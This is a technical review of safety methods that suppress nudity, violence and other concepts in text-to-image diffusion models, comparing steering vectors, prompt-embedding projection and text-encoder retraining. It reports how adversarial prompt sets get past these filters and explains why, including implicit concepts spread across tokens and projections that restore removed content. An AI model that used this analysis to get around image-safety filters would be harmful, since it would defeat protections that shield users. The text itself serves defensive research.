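Much of the evidence for fixed directions in Stable Diffusion's bottleneck consists of a few example pictures. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested fixed vectors on thousands of prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained one vector against sexual content and one against violence, and added both to the bottleneck at every sampling step. The share of inappropriate images, as measured by two automatic classifiers, fell from 41% to 27%. Later papers call the method SDID or SDisc.

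### Training a vector to replace a missing word

The method needs no human labels, because the diffusion model makes its own training images. To find a vector for "female", Li and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Generate 1,000 images with a prompt that names the concept, such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Add noise to one of them, at a random noise level.
3. Let the frozen model predict that noise, but with the prompt "a photo of a person" and with a vector $c$ added to the bottleneck activations.
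4. Adjust $c$ to reduce the error, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for 10,000 rounds.

The best vector is

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \sum_{x,y}\sum_t \left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(x_t^+,\, t,\, \pi(y^-),\, c\big)\right\|^2$$

where $x_t^+$ is a noised image made with the full prompt, $y^-$ is the shortened prompt and $\pi$ is the text encoder. The images show women but the shortened prompt doesn't mention gender, so $c$ can lower the error only by supplying what the prompt leaves out.

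This objective is closely related to classifier-free guidance. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the noise that could have produced a given noisy image. The model generated the training images from the full prompt, so its prediction with that prompt approximates this average. Training therefore pushes the prediction for "person" plus $c$ toward the prediction for "woman". This makes $c$ a fixed substitute for the difference between predictions that guidance recomputes at each step.

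The vector has 1,280 channels at each of 64 positions, or 81,920 numbers, so it can also store where things are in the picture. Vectors that Li and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs picked up the centred position of the faces. Still, a "running" vector trained on pictures of dogs also worked on cats and people. About 200 training images were enough for a gender vector. *SCALEX* later extracted directions that match text prompts without any training, though it was designed to explore concepts and bias.

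### Why reversing "sexual" worked less well than learning "anti-sexual"

The obvious way to block sexual content is to learn a "sexual" vector and subtract it. Li and colleagues tried this by learning a vector from the prompts "a sexual person" and "a person" and multiplying it by −1.

They also learned the opposite concept directly, using a negative prompt, which adds a term to guidance that pushes each sampling step away from whatever the prompt names. They generated images of "a gorgeous person" with the negative prompt "sexual", then trained a vector to reproduce those images from "a gorgeous person" alone. The vector had to make up for the missing negative prompt, so it came to represent "anti-sexual". On the 931 sexual prompts in I2P, the classifiers flagged these shares of images:

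| Method | Images flagged |
|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 37.5% |
| "Sexual" vector, reversed | 29.8% |
| "Anti-sexual" vector | 21.7% |

Reversal therefore achieved only about half the reduction. Li and colleagues suggest that training the "anti-sexual" vector aims directly at reducing harmful content, while reversal extrapolates in a direction that training never covered. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kwon and colleagues reduced smiles with negative multiples that their training had never used either.

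It may matter that removing nudity requires the model to draw clothes, whereas removing a smile leaves a neutral face. The images used to learn the "anti-sexual" vector show what to draw instead of nudity, while those used for the "sexual" vector mostly don't. If this is right, subtracting a concept's vector is a weak way to remove the concept whenever something else must take its place, and a vector that removes it well partly represents the replacement.

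The experiment leaves several other explanations open:

- **Strength.** If both vectors lay on the same line, they could still differ in length, and −1 might simply be too weak. Testing the reversed vector at several strengths, at matched image quality, would settle this.
- **Training prompts.** Li and colleagues point out that "a gorgeous woman" can lead to nudity without asking for it. The "anti-sexual" vector therefore had practice on a suggestive prompt, of which I2P has many, while the "sexual" vector came from an explicit one.
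- **Scoring.** Nudity detectors can flag harmless pictures of swimwear or sportswear, according to *ASCG* (2026), which presents another method of suppressing concepts. A vector that adds more clothing could then score better without removing more explicit content.

The result shows that a vector can represent a concept well enough without being useful for removing it, but it doesn't prove that "sexual" and "anti-sexual" are different directions.

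### Broad concepts are harder to learn

Li and colleagues found it difficult to train a single vector for "safety", so they trained one for each of the seven I2P categories: sexual content, violence, hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking content and illegal activity. They then added the vectors together, starting with those that worked best alone. Each addition removed more inappropriate content but also lowered image quality, so the final method uses only "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence".

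They describe hate as an abstract concept that covers many kinds of picture. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a benchmark of removal methods, leaves hate out because hatefulness depends heavily on context and often has no distinctive visual signature. A single shift in the bottleneck can't easily represent a concept whose examples have little visible in common.

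The loss of quality probably comes from the length of the combined vector. Li and colleagues saw images drift away from the prompt when the vector was long. Seven perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one 2.6 times as long as each, and the sum is longer still if the vectors point partly in the same direction.

Even when a concept is easy to recognize visually, a model's images of it can be unbalanced. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated 60 images with the prompt "nudity" and counted 89 exposed female body parts but only one male. They found that several removal methods, including their own, were less effective against male nudity. A vector trained on the model's own images could easily have the same weakness.

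### Results on ordinary unsafe prompts

For the main test, Li and colleagues generated five images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. They counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 detects inappropriate content more generally. They also combined their vectors with two existing safeguards, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and ESD. SLD uses guidance to push sampling away from unsafe concepts. ESD changes the model's weights, and the version in this test targeted nudity.

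| Method | All I2P | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Vectors alone | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| SLD | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| SLD with vectors | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ESD | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| ESD with vectors | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

On the unprotected model, the two vectors reduced the share of inappropriate images in every category, including those they weren't trained on. But more than a quarter of the images were still inappropriate, and SLD alone did better.

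Adding the vectors to SLD removed a fifth of the unsafe content that SLD left, and two fifths of the sexual content, so the vectors catch some content that SLD misses. But the benefits overlap. If the vectors had removed the same proportion as they did from the unprotected model, the combined rate would have been 0.13 instead of 0.16. Combining the vectors with ESD was no better than using the vectors alone, except on sexual content and, slightly, self-harm.

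The vectors also helped when the prompt asked for safe content. When prompts included phrases such as "no nudity", NudeNet still flagged 43% of the unprotected model's images. The "anti-sexual" vector reduced this to 26%.

The vectors made results on ordinary prompts slightly worse. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they raised FID from 14.09 to 15.98 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.33 to 31.03. In the same test, SLD had an FID of 19.35 and ESD had 15.36, and both had lower CLIP scores than the vectors.

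All these rates depend on the classifiers. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Q16 only for categories other than nudity, because Q16 was trained on inappropriate content in general. Li and colleagues count an image if either classifier flags it, so their rates cover more than nudity even on the sexual prompts.

### Gender balance

Li and colleagues used the same kind of vector to vary the gender of people in pictures of 36 professions. For each image they chose the "male" or "female" vector with equal probability and added it to the bottleneck. They measured imbalance with a deviation ratio,

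$$\Delta = \max_c \frac{|N_c/N - 1/C|}{1-1/C}$$

where $N_c$ of the $N$ images show group $c$ and $C$ is the number of groups. With two genders, 0 is an even split and 1 means that every image shows the same gender.

The vectors reduced the average gender ratio from 0.68 to 0.17, so the larger gender's average share fell from 84% to about 58%. UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights for each profession, reduced the ratio to 0.22. When the prompts included the word "successful", which tends to produce images of men, the ratio was 0.23 with the vectors and 0.52 with UCE. For race, the vectors reduced the ratio from 0.56 to 0.23.

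The values behind these averages vary widely by profession. The value for doctors fell from 0.92 to 0.00, but construction workers stayed at 0.80, hairdressers at 0.72 and nurses at 0.62. The same vector changed the gender of a doctor but often not that of a construction worker, so the strength needed depends on the prompt. A removal vector of fixed strength would likewise be too weak for some prompts.

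Later tests of the same method were less favourable. In *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Azam and Akhtar (2025) report ratios of 0.96 for nurses and 0.51 for teachers, compared with the 0.62 and 0.04 that Li and colleagues found. The 0.51 for teachers is worse than the unprotected model's 0.30.

Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025), in *RespoDiff*, found that the gender vectors raised FID on COCO captions from 14.09 to 23.59, a much larger increase than the safety vectors caused. They also saw unrealistic outfits, and women who too often looked sad or elderly. Li and colleagues had checked the gender images with CLIP score, which hardly changed (27.33 against 27.51), but CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt and can miss such faults.

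### A better way to train the vector

Sreelatha and colleagues attribute these faults to training the vector to reconstruct particular images, because it also learns whatever those images have in common. They instead start from a partly denoised image made with a neutral prompt, such as "a person". They train a first module so that, on this image, the model's prediction with the neutral prompt matches its prediction with the target prompt, such as "a woman". A second module pulls the prediction back towards what the original model would produce for the neutral prompt.

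For unsafe content, the newer method still learns "anti-sexual" and "anti-violence" directions through negative prompts. Its I2P rate was 0.16, compared with 0.27 for the earlier vectors, and was about the same as the rate for those vectors combined with SLD. Its CLIP score was slightly higher than with the earlier vectors, but its FID was worse, at 17.89 compared with 15.98.

In their fairness experiments, both modules are constant vectors added to the bottleneck, so their sum is a single fixed vector. This vector lowered the gender ratio to 0.14, with an FID of 14.91. At least some of the problem with the earlier gender vectors therefore came from how Li and colleagues trained them, not from a limit on what a fixed vector can do.

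### Results on adversarial prompts

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, which presents a safeguard that filters prompt embeddings, also tested the vectors of Li and colleagues on four adversarial prompt sets. They scored attacks by whether nudity appeared. The vectors gave little protection:

| Prompt set | Unprotected model | With vectors | Expected from a constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
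| P4D | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.96 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.89 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.831 | 0.696 | 0.69 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.52 |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes that the strength of nudity follows a bell curve across images, that a classifier flags every image above a threshold, and that the vector lowers the strength by the same amount in every image. The drop from 37.5% to 21.7% of images flagged on I2P's sexual prompts then corresponds to a shift of about 0.46 standard deviations. The same shift barely reduces the share of flagged images when nearly all of them are far above the threshold.

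The calculation comes close to the measured rates for the first three sets. The vector may therefore work about as well on these prompts as on ordinary ones, but still be too weak for them. The calculation doesn't fit the UnlearnDiffAtk results, where the vectors made no difference. However, that column has other odd results, such as ESD's score of 0.761, which is worse than no protection. The calculation also combines tests that used different classifiers, so it can only suggest an explanation.

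In the same table's I2P column, the entries for the vectors (0.270) and the unprotected model (0.178) almost certainly measure different things. The 0.270 matches the average that Li and colleagues reported over all seven categories, for which the unprotected model scored 0.41, so the fair comparison is 0.41 with 0.27. Yoon and colleagues describe their own measure as nudity only, following Gong and colleagues, who use NudeNet without Q16. If the two entries were comparable, the vectors would have increased unsafe content by half, which would contradict the fall from 0.38 to 0.22 on sexual prompts.

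The vectors had the lowest FID, 22.99, among the methods for which Yoon and colleagues report one. This score compares a method's images with the unprotected model's instead of with real photographs, so it measures how much the method changes ordinary pictures and isn't comparable with the 15.98 above. A gentle shift preserves ordinary pictures but does little against a prompt that strongly evokes nudity. A stronger vector might block more of those prompts, but it could also make harmless images match their prompts less closely.

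## How are prompts projected away from unsafe concepts?

Li and colleagues' bottleneck vectors did little against prompts that strongly evoke nudity. Another approach is to change the prompt embedding before it reaches the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer uses the same embedding at every sampling step, so a single edit affects them all. The edit needs no training images, because the text encoder can turn a concept's name into a vector. It can also catch prompts that a list of banned words would miss. Yoon and colleagues point out that even adversarial prompts that people can't read become vectors in the same space as ordinary prompts, so a safeguard can compare them with unsafe phrases.

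Their method, SAFREE (2024), makes this comparison and then projects the unsafe part out of selected tokens. It leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### How SAFREE filters a prompt

1. **Define the concept.** The user lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of a matrix $C$, and $P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$ projects any vector onto the concept subspace that they span.
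2. **Score each token.** SAFREE masks out token $i$, averages the prompt's remaining token vectors to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, and measures the length of the part outside the concept subspace, $\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\|$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If this length is large, the prompt has moved away from the concept without token $i$, so the token probably carried some of the concept.
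3. **Flag the suspicious tokens.** SAFREE flags a token if its score is more than 1% above the average score of the other tokens.
4. **Project the flagged tokens.** Each flagged token vector $p$ becomes $P_{\text{in}}(I-P_C)\,p$. The factor $(I-P_C)$ removes the component in the concept subspace. $P_{\text{in}}$ then projects the result onto the input space, which is the span of the averages from step 2. Other tokens stay as they were.
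5. **Choose how many sampling steps to protect.** SAFREE compares the original embedding with the projected one and uses the filtered embedding for steps up to $t' = 10\cdot\text{sigmoid}(1-\cos(p, p_{\text{proj}}))$, rounded to a whole number. The remaining steps use the original prompt.
6. **Adjust the image features.** During the protected steps, SAFREE splits the denoiser's features into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry overall structure, style and colour. Where the filtered prompt makes a low-frequency component larger than the original prompt does, SAFREE scales it down.

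The formula in step 5 changes the number of protected steps only slightly, from 5 when the cosine is 1 to 7 when it is 0. In a run of 100 steps, which Yoon and colleagues used for their timing tests, the original unsafe prompt would therefore guide more than 90 steps. The method can still work if the protected steps come first, since early steps determine an image's coarse content.

### How the concept can come back

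The projection onto the input space can restore part of what SAFREE has just removed. Suppose the concept lies along $(1, 0)$, the input space is the line along $(1, 1)$, and a flagged token is $p = (1, 1)$. Removing the concept gives

$$(I-P_C)\,p = (0, 1)$$

and projecting this onto the input space gives

$$P_{\text{in}}\,(0,1) = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

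The token's unsafe component was 1, fell to 0 and is now 0.5, so half of it has returned.

More generally, for a single concept direction $c$ of length 1 and a token in the input space, the fraction of the unsafe component that returns is $1-\|P_{\text{in}}c\|^2$. Nothing returns if the concept direction lies in the span of the prompt's vectors, and almost everything returns if it is nearly perpendicular to them. Less of the component probably returns when a prompt names the concept than when it only hints at it.

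In exchange, the edited token is still a combination of vectors computed from the prompt. Yoon and colleagues wanted this because replacing a token with something unrelated disrupts the sentence and pushes the embedding outside its original space, which lowers image quality.

Reversing the order gives $(I-P_C)P_{\text{in}}\,p = (0, 1)$, which has no unsafe component but lies outside the input space. In this example, only the zero vector lies in the input space and has no unsafe component. When a prompt has many more tokens than there are concept phrases, some nonzero vectors usually satisfy both conditions. SAFREE applies each projection once, whereas alternating the two many times would converge to one of these vectors.

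### Scores and retests

Yoon and colleagues report these attack success rates for nudity:

| Prompt set | SD 1.4 | With SAFREE | SDXL | With SAFREE | SD3 | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 0.178 | 0.034 | – | – | – | – |
| P4D | 0.987 | 0.384 | 0.709 | 0.285 | 0.715 | 0.271 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.831 | 0.114 | 0.532 | 0.241 | 0.646 | 0.430 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.957 | 0.585 | 0.501 | 0.169 | 0.528 | 0.165 |
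| UnlearnDiffAtk | 0.697 | 0.282 | 0.345 | 0.246 | 0.598 | 0.302 |

SAFREE removed most of the nudity on ordinary prompts, but over half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE, a method that changes the model's weights, had lower rates of nudity on all five prompt sets (0.183 on MMA-Diffusion). It also damaged ordinary images more, with a CLIP score of 29.4 on everyday captions, compared with 31.1 for SAFREE and 31.3 for the unprotected model.

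With SAFREE, SDXL and SD3 had lower rates than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on P4D and MMA-Diffusion, but higher rates on Ring-A-Bell. Both models also had lower rates without SAFREE, probably because the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts were tuned against earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, so the lower rates don't show that SAFREE suits newer models better. The results do show that SAFREE also works on SD3, a diffusion transformer.

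Other groups measured much higher attack success rates against SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell with Stable Diffusion 1.4 than the original 0.114. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.558 on 380 prompts, and *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.766. *TEA*'s results on the other two prompt sets that Yoon and colleagues also used are closer to the original ones, at 0.489 on P4D and 0.412 on MMA-Diffusion. Differences in prompt selection and detector settings may explain some of the gap on Ring-A-Bell, but the original figure is not a safe estimate for that set.

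SAFREE can also remove an artist's style. Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose the artist of each image from a list. It recognised Van Gogh in 95% of images before filtering and 35% after. For the other artists, whose styles should have survived, recognition fell from 95% to 85%. Na, Kang and colleagues repeated the test in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) and found 45% for Van Gogh and 75% for the others. With 20 prompts per artist, the difference between 35% and 45% is two images. Both tests showed some damage to other artists' styles, perhaps because the embedding of "Van Gogh" shares a component with the embeddings of other painters' names.

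### Projection or finding the right tokens?

Yoon and colleagues tested parts of the method separately. In one version, they replaced the flagged tokens with null embeddings, which carry no content, instead of projecting them.

| Version | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 0.987 | 0.957 | – | 31.3 |
| Null embeddings | 0.430 | 0.512 | 37.6 | 30.9 |
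| Projection | 0.417 | 0.597 | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| Projection, chosen number of steps | 0.461 | 0.598 | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Projection, image features adjusted | 0.410 | 0.588 | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| Full SAFREE | 0.384 | 0.585 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Null embeddings gave almost the same protection as projection on P4D and better protection on MMA-Diffusion. Most of the safety benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right tokens. Projection mainly preserves image quality, but the gain is small, at about one point of FID and 0.2 points of CLIP score.

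We would expect the weaker result for projection on MMA-Diffusion if projecting onto the input space brings some of the concept back. But the experiment can't confirm this, because it has no version that only removes the concept component. A version that projected randomly chosen tokens would also help show how much the flagging contributes.

Even after SAFREE blanked every flagged token, 43% of the P4D prompts and 51% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still produced nudity. Either SAFREE missed some unsafe tokens or the tokens it left alone also carried the concept.

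### A softer projection that removes the concept last

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) revises the projection for newer generators. A small classifier first grades the prompt embedding for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system then blocks the worst prompts, passes harmless ones unchanged, and sends those in between to an embedding filter called SAGE.

SAGE chooses its concept subspace according to the grades. Its full list has 34 phrases in English and Chinese, but for a gory prompt with no sexual content, it uses only the 11 phrases for gore. This avoids removing directions unrelated to the prompt. To score a token, SAGE replaces it and runs the whole prompt through the text encoder again. It then divides the token's score by the other tokens' average score to get a ratio $r_i$.

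SAFREE's threshold treats a token just below it and a token just above it completely differently. SAGE instead blends the original vector $p_i$ with the projected vector $\hat p_i$:

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat p_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{r_i-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right)$$

The sensitivity $\alpha$ depends on the category and the model. The parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply the blend changes and has separate values above and below the threshold. SAGE also reverses the order of SAFREE's projections, so $\hat p_i = (I-P_C)P_{\text{in}}\,p_i$ has no component left in the concept subspace. In the two-dimensional example, $\hat p_i$ is $(0, 1)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.5)$. But the blending can leave some of the concept in the token. A token exactly at the threshold has $\gamma_i = 0.5$, so it keeps half of its unsafe component and ends up at $(0.5, 1)$.

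Wang and colleagues compared the two filters on prompts that their classifier had flagged. They used an automatic judge to count how many originally unsafe images became safe and how many harmless images changed in meaning.

| Model | Made safe: SAFREE | Made safe: SAGE | Harmless images altered: SAFREE | Harmless images altered: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
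| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE did better than SAFREE on every model and by both measures. The two methods differ in several ways, including SAGE's use of the filtered embedding at every sampling step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reversing the projections.

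SAGE still left 32% to 70% of the unsafe images unsafe. The complete InGuard system reached a safety rate of about 98% because it also blocks prompts and stops generation when a detector finds unsafe content in a partly finished image. In this system, projection mostly gives users a safe picture instead of a refusal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SAGE depends on the classifier and a finite list of concepts, and that it can fail to remove implicit content.

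### When no token names the concept

A sentence can describe a nude person, a protected character or an aeroplane without naming one. SAFREE's scoring could fail on such a prompt because it depends on single tokens standing out. If ten tokens contribute equally to the concept, masking any one of them gives the same score, so no score is 1% above the average of the others and SAFREE flags nothing.

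SAFREE can still help with indirect prompts. Many I2P prompts are suggestive rather than explicit, and SAFREE reduced the rate on that set from 0.178 to 0.034. Some words in a suggestive prompt may be close enough to the unsafe concept for SAFREE to detect them.

Even when a prompt names the concept, the concept isn't confined to one token. In Farashah and colleagues' example, "a nude woman in a forest", self-attention inside the text encoder adds information from "nude" to the vectors for "woman" and "forest". In CLIP's text encoder, information can flow only to later tokens, while in T5, another encoder that newer models use, it can flow in both directions. Removing the concept from the vector for "nude" therefore leaves traces of it in the other vectors.

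Xiong and colleagues respond to this by editing the whole embedding at once. Their method, Semantic Surgery, encodes the concept's name and a blank prompt, and takes the difference $\Delta e = e_{\text{concept}} - e_{\text{blank}}$ over the full sequence of token vectors. It then subtracts this difference from the prompt embedding $e$, scaled by an estimate of whether the concept is present:

$$e' = e - \hat\rho\,\Delta e, \qquad \hat\rho = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\cos(e,\Delta e)-\beta}{0.02}\right)$$

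For nudity, $\beta$ is −0.06. A prompt with a cosine of −0.02 gets $\hat\rho \approx 0.88$, so the method subtracts most of the difference. A prompt with a cosine of −0.10 gets 0.12, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the method leaves it unchanged. Because the sigmoid is steep, $\hat\rho$ mainly determines whether the method subtracts, not how much. That choice requires only that safe and unsafe prompts be separable, but the subtraction relies on the stronger assumption that adding a concept to any prompt moves its embedding by about the same vector.

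When several concepts are present, Semantic Surgery joins their names with commas and encodes them as one phrase. Subtracting separate vectors for "gull" and "sparrow" would remove their shared bird features twice.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on ten kinds of object, using descriptions such as "A sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an aeroplane. The unprotected model drew the object for 87.2% of these prompts. The subtraction alone reduced this to 6.4%, compared with 10.0% for Receler and 13.8% for MACE, two methods that change the model's weights. This is good evidence that a whole-prompt vector can capture a concept that the prompt describes without naming, although the test didn't include SAFREE. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate was 1.05% for the subtraction alone and 55.8% for SAFREE.

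Unrelated prompts can also remain unchanged. After Xiong and colleagues removed 100 artists' styles, the FID and CLIP score on everyday captions were identical to those of the original model, which suggests that the method did not affect those captions. Removing nudity improved FID from 14.04 to 12.2 but lowered CLIP score from 31.34 to 30.75, so the nudity safeguard must have altered some harmless images.

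### Retraining the text encoder instead

Farashah and colleagues argue that projection during sampling remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts and requires extra computation for every image. Their alternative, TEA (Text Encoder Alignment), changes the text encoder's weights once and leaves the denoiser unchanged.

A language model generated 50 prompts containing nudity and five safe versions of each. For example, one safe version of "topless woman in garden" is "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small network, the discriminator, learns to classify a single token vector as coming from an unsafe or a safe prompt. The text encoder learns to make the discriminator fail, while a second term in its training loss keeps the vectors of safe prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

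The method rests on a bound. Let $R_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $R_{\text{safe}}$ be the probabilities that prompts of each kind produce an image with the concept. Then

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}$$

where $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference, over a set of classifiers $\mathcal H$, between how often a classifier flags the embeddings of unsafe prompts and how often it flags those of safe ones. If no classifier in the set can achieve a difference of more than 2 percentage points, unsafe prompts produce the concept at most 2 points more often than safe ones.

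The set $\mathcal H$ must include classifiers that separate embeddings by how likely the denoiser is to draw the concept from them. Farashah and colleagues tested their encoder with a linear classifier on averaged token vectors. The classifier separated unsafe from safe prompts less well than before at every transformer layer, but a nonlinear denoiser might still distinguish them. The bound also applies only to prompts from the same distribution as the unsafe prompts used to define it, so protection against other adversarial prompts must be tested experimentally.

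On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA reduced the attack success rate to 1.2% on MMA-Diffusion, 0% on Ring-A-Bell and 2.2% on P4D, compared with between 41% and 77% for SAFREE. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average attack success rate over the three sets was 42.8% without protection, 25.1% with SAFREE and 7.5% with TEA. These results support the criticism of SAFREE, but not of every edit made during sampling, because Farashah and colleagues didn't test Semantic Surgery. TEA also lowered image quality more than SAFREE did. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, its CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.72, compared with 31.15 for SAFREE and 31.45 for the original model.

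Farashah and colleagues then tested whether TEA needs to act on every token by training another encoder on only the words they had marked as carrying the concept in each training prompt. The success rate rose from 1.2% to 28.3% on MMA-Diffusion and from 2.2% to 7.0% on P4D, but stayed at 0% on Ring-A-Bell. This is the clearest evidence that the other tokens carry enough of the concept to matter, and it suggests that SAFREE would leave some nudity even if it flagged every explicit word. Farashah and colleagues also note that marking the right words can be impossible, because a whole sentence may define the concept.

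Another experiment by Farashah and colleagues bears on whether removing nudity requires examples of what to draw instead, which was one possible explanation for the success of Li and colleagues' "anti-sexual" vector. Most of TEA's safe prompts mention clothes, so they made a second set by deleting the unsafe words without adding clothing. The average success rate rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%, so this method, at least, doesn't need explicit examples of a replacement.

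The retrained encoders also worked in FLUX.1-dev, which uses two of the same text encoders as Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without further training, they reduced the rate on MMA-Diffusion from 67.9% to 12.2%. On Ring-A-Bell, the rate fell only from 72.2% to 48.1%, but some of the flagged images showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. Measured with LlavaGuard, a model that judges the safety of the whole image, the rate fell from 46.8% to 16.5%.

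### When the denoiser supplies the concept

Sometimes the unwanted concept comes from the denoiser rather than the prompt embedding. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a road. The denoiser has learned that roads often have trees beside them, so it may draw trees even after a filter has removed every trace of them from the text. A safeguard that reads only the prompt can't detect this.

Semantic Surgery therefore has an optional second pass. It generates an image, runs a detector on it, and starts again with a stronger subtraction if the detector finds the concept. This reduced the failure rate on the indirect object descriptions from 6.4% to 2.0%. The second pass also made the model slightly worse at drawing other objects, partly because the detector sometimes misclassified a truck as a car and triggered an unnecessary correction.

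On I2P, the second pass reduced nudity detections from 47 to 1, while SAFREE had 82. But NudeNet both triggered the second pass and counted the remaining failures, so any nudity it can't detect would be missed both times. The 47 detections before the second pass are a fairer measure of the text edit, because the drop to 1 partly reflects using the same detector twice. The object test avoids this problem by using one detector for feedback and another for scoring.

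Na and colleagues use the picture to guide the text edit while sampling is still under way. At a sampling step, their method, Safe Text Embedding Guidance, computes the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ and scores its safety with a function $g$. It then works backwards through the denoiser to find how a small change in the prompt embedding $c$ would affect that score, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises it:

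$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g\big(\hat x_0(x_t, c)\big)$$

For nudity, $g$ is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores, and for violence it is minus the CLIP score between the image and a text about violence. The method needs no list of unsafe tokens, so it can respond to a concept that the whole sentence implies or that the denoiser adds. But the direction depends on the current image and step, so we can infer little from the method's success about whether one fixed vector can represent the concept.

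Na and colleagues also applied the safety signal directly to the noisy image. On everyday captions, this gave a worse FID than changing the embedding (26.9 against 22.0). SAFREE scored 28.4 and the unprotected model 23.2. Na and colleagues argue that changing the embedding favours images that are both safer and likely under the original model, whereas changing the noisy image directly can produce images the model would rarely generate. For Van Gogh's style, recognition fell to 30%, compared with 45% for SAFREE, and recognition of the other artists was 85%, compared with 75%.

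Their violence tests provide more independent evidence than their main nudity tests, because CLIP guided the edit and GPT-4o judged the result. In the nudity tests, NudeNet again did both. On Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts, the share of safe images rose from 11% to 70% on FLUX at the strongest setting, and from 12% to 68% on SD3. A milder setting on FLUX kept images closer to the originals, but only 28% of them were safe.

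## How does steering work inside attention and transformer layers?

Diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 lack the bottleneck where Li and colleagues add their vectors, and a prompt filter can't detect a concept that the denoiser adds by itself. Several groups have therefore looked for directions in the layers that combine text and image information. A network has dozens of these layers, so the methods differ in how many vectors they need and how they set the strength at each layer.

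### Steering the output of cross-attention

In U-Nets, and in the few diffusion transformers such as SANA that keep separate cross-attention layers, each of these layers produces one vector per image patch and adds it to that patch's representation. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, find concept directions in these outputs without any training:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "boys talking" and "boys talking, nudity". They used 50 pairs for a concrete concept such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract one such as nudity.
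2. Generate an image from each prompt, using the same random seed within a pair, and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every sampling step.
3. Average the outputs over all image patches and all pairs.
4. Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1.

This gives a separate difference of means, $s$, for each layer and step. Averaging over patches discards position, so these vectors can't store where a face or a mouth should be, as h-space vectors can. During generation, CASteer changes the output $c$ for each patch to

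$$c' = c - \max\big(\beta\,\langle s, c\rangle,\ 0\big)\,s$$

The amount the rule subtracts from a patch's output therefore depends on how far that output already extends along $s$. In a picture of Snoopy, the product is high for the patches that form Snoopy and low elsewhere. With $\beta = 1$ the rule projects the concept out, and with $\beta = 2$, the main setting, it reflects the output. The maximum in the formula, which Gaintseva and colleagues call clipping, leaves outputs with a negative component along $s$ unchanged, so reflection can't add the concept to them.

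They also tried subtracting a fixed amount, with clipping. They measured how well images from Snoopy prompts still matched "Snoopy", and how much images of Mickey Mouse changed:

| Amount subtracted | Snoopy, CLIP score (lower is better) | Mickey, FID from original images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | – |
| Fixed, strength 1 | 76.5 | 53.4 |
| Fixed, strength 2 | 72.8 | 139.5 |
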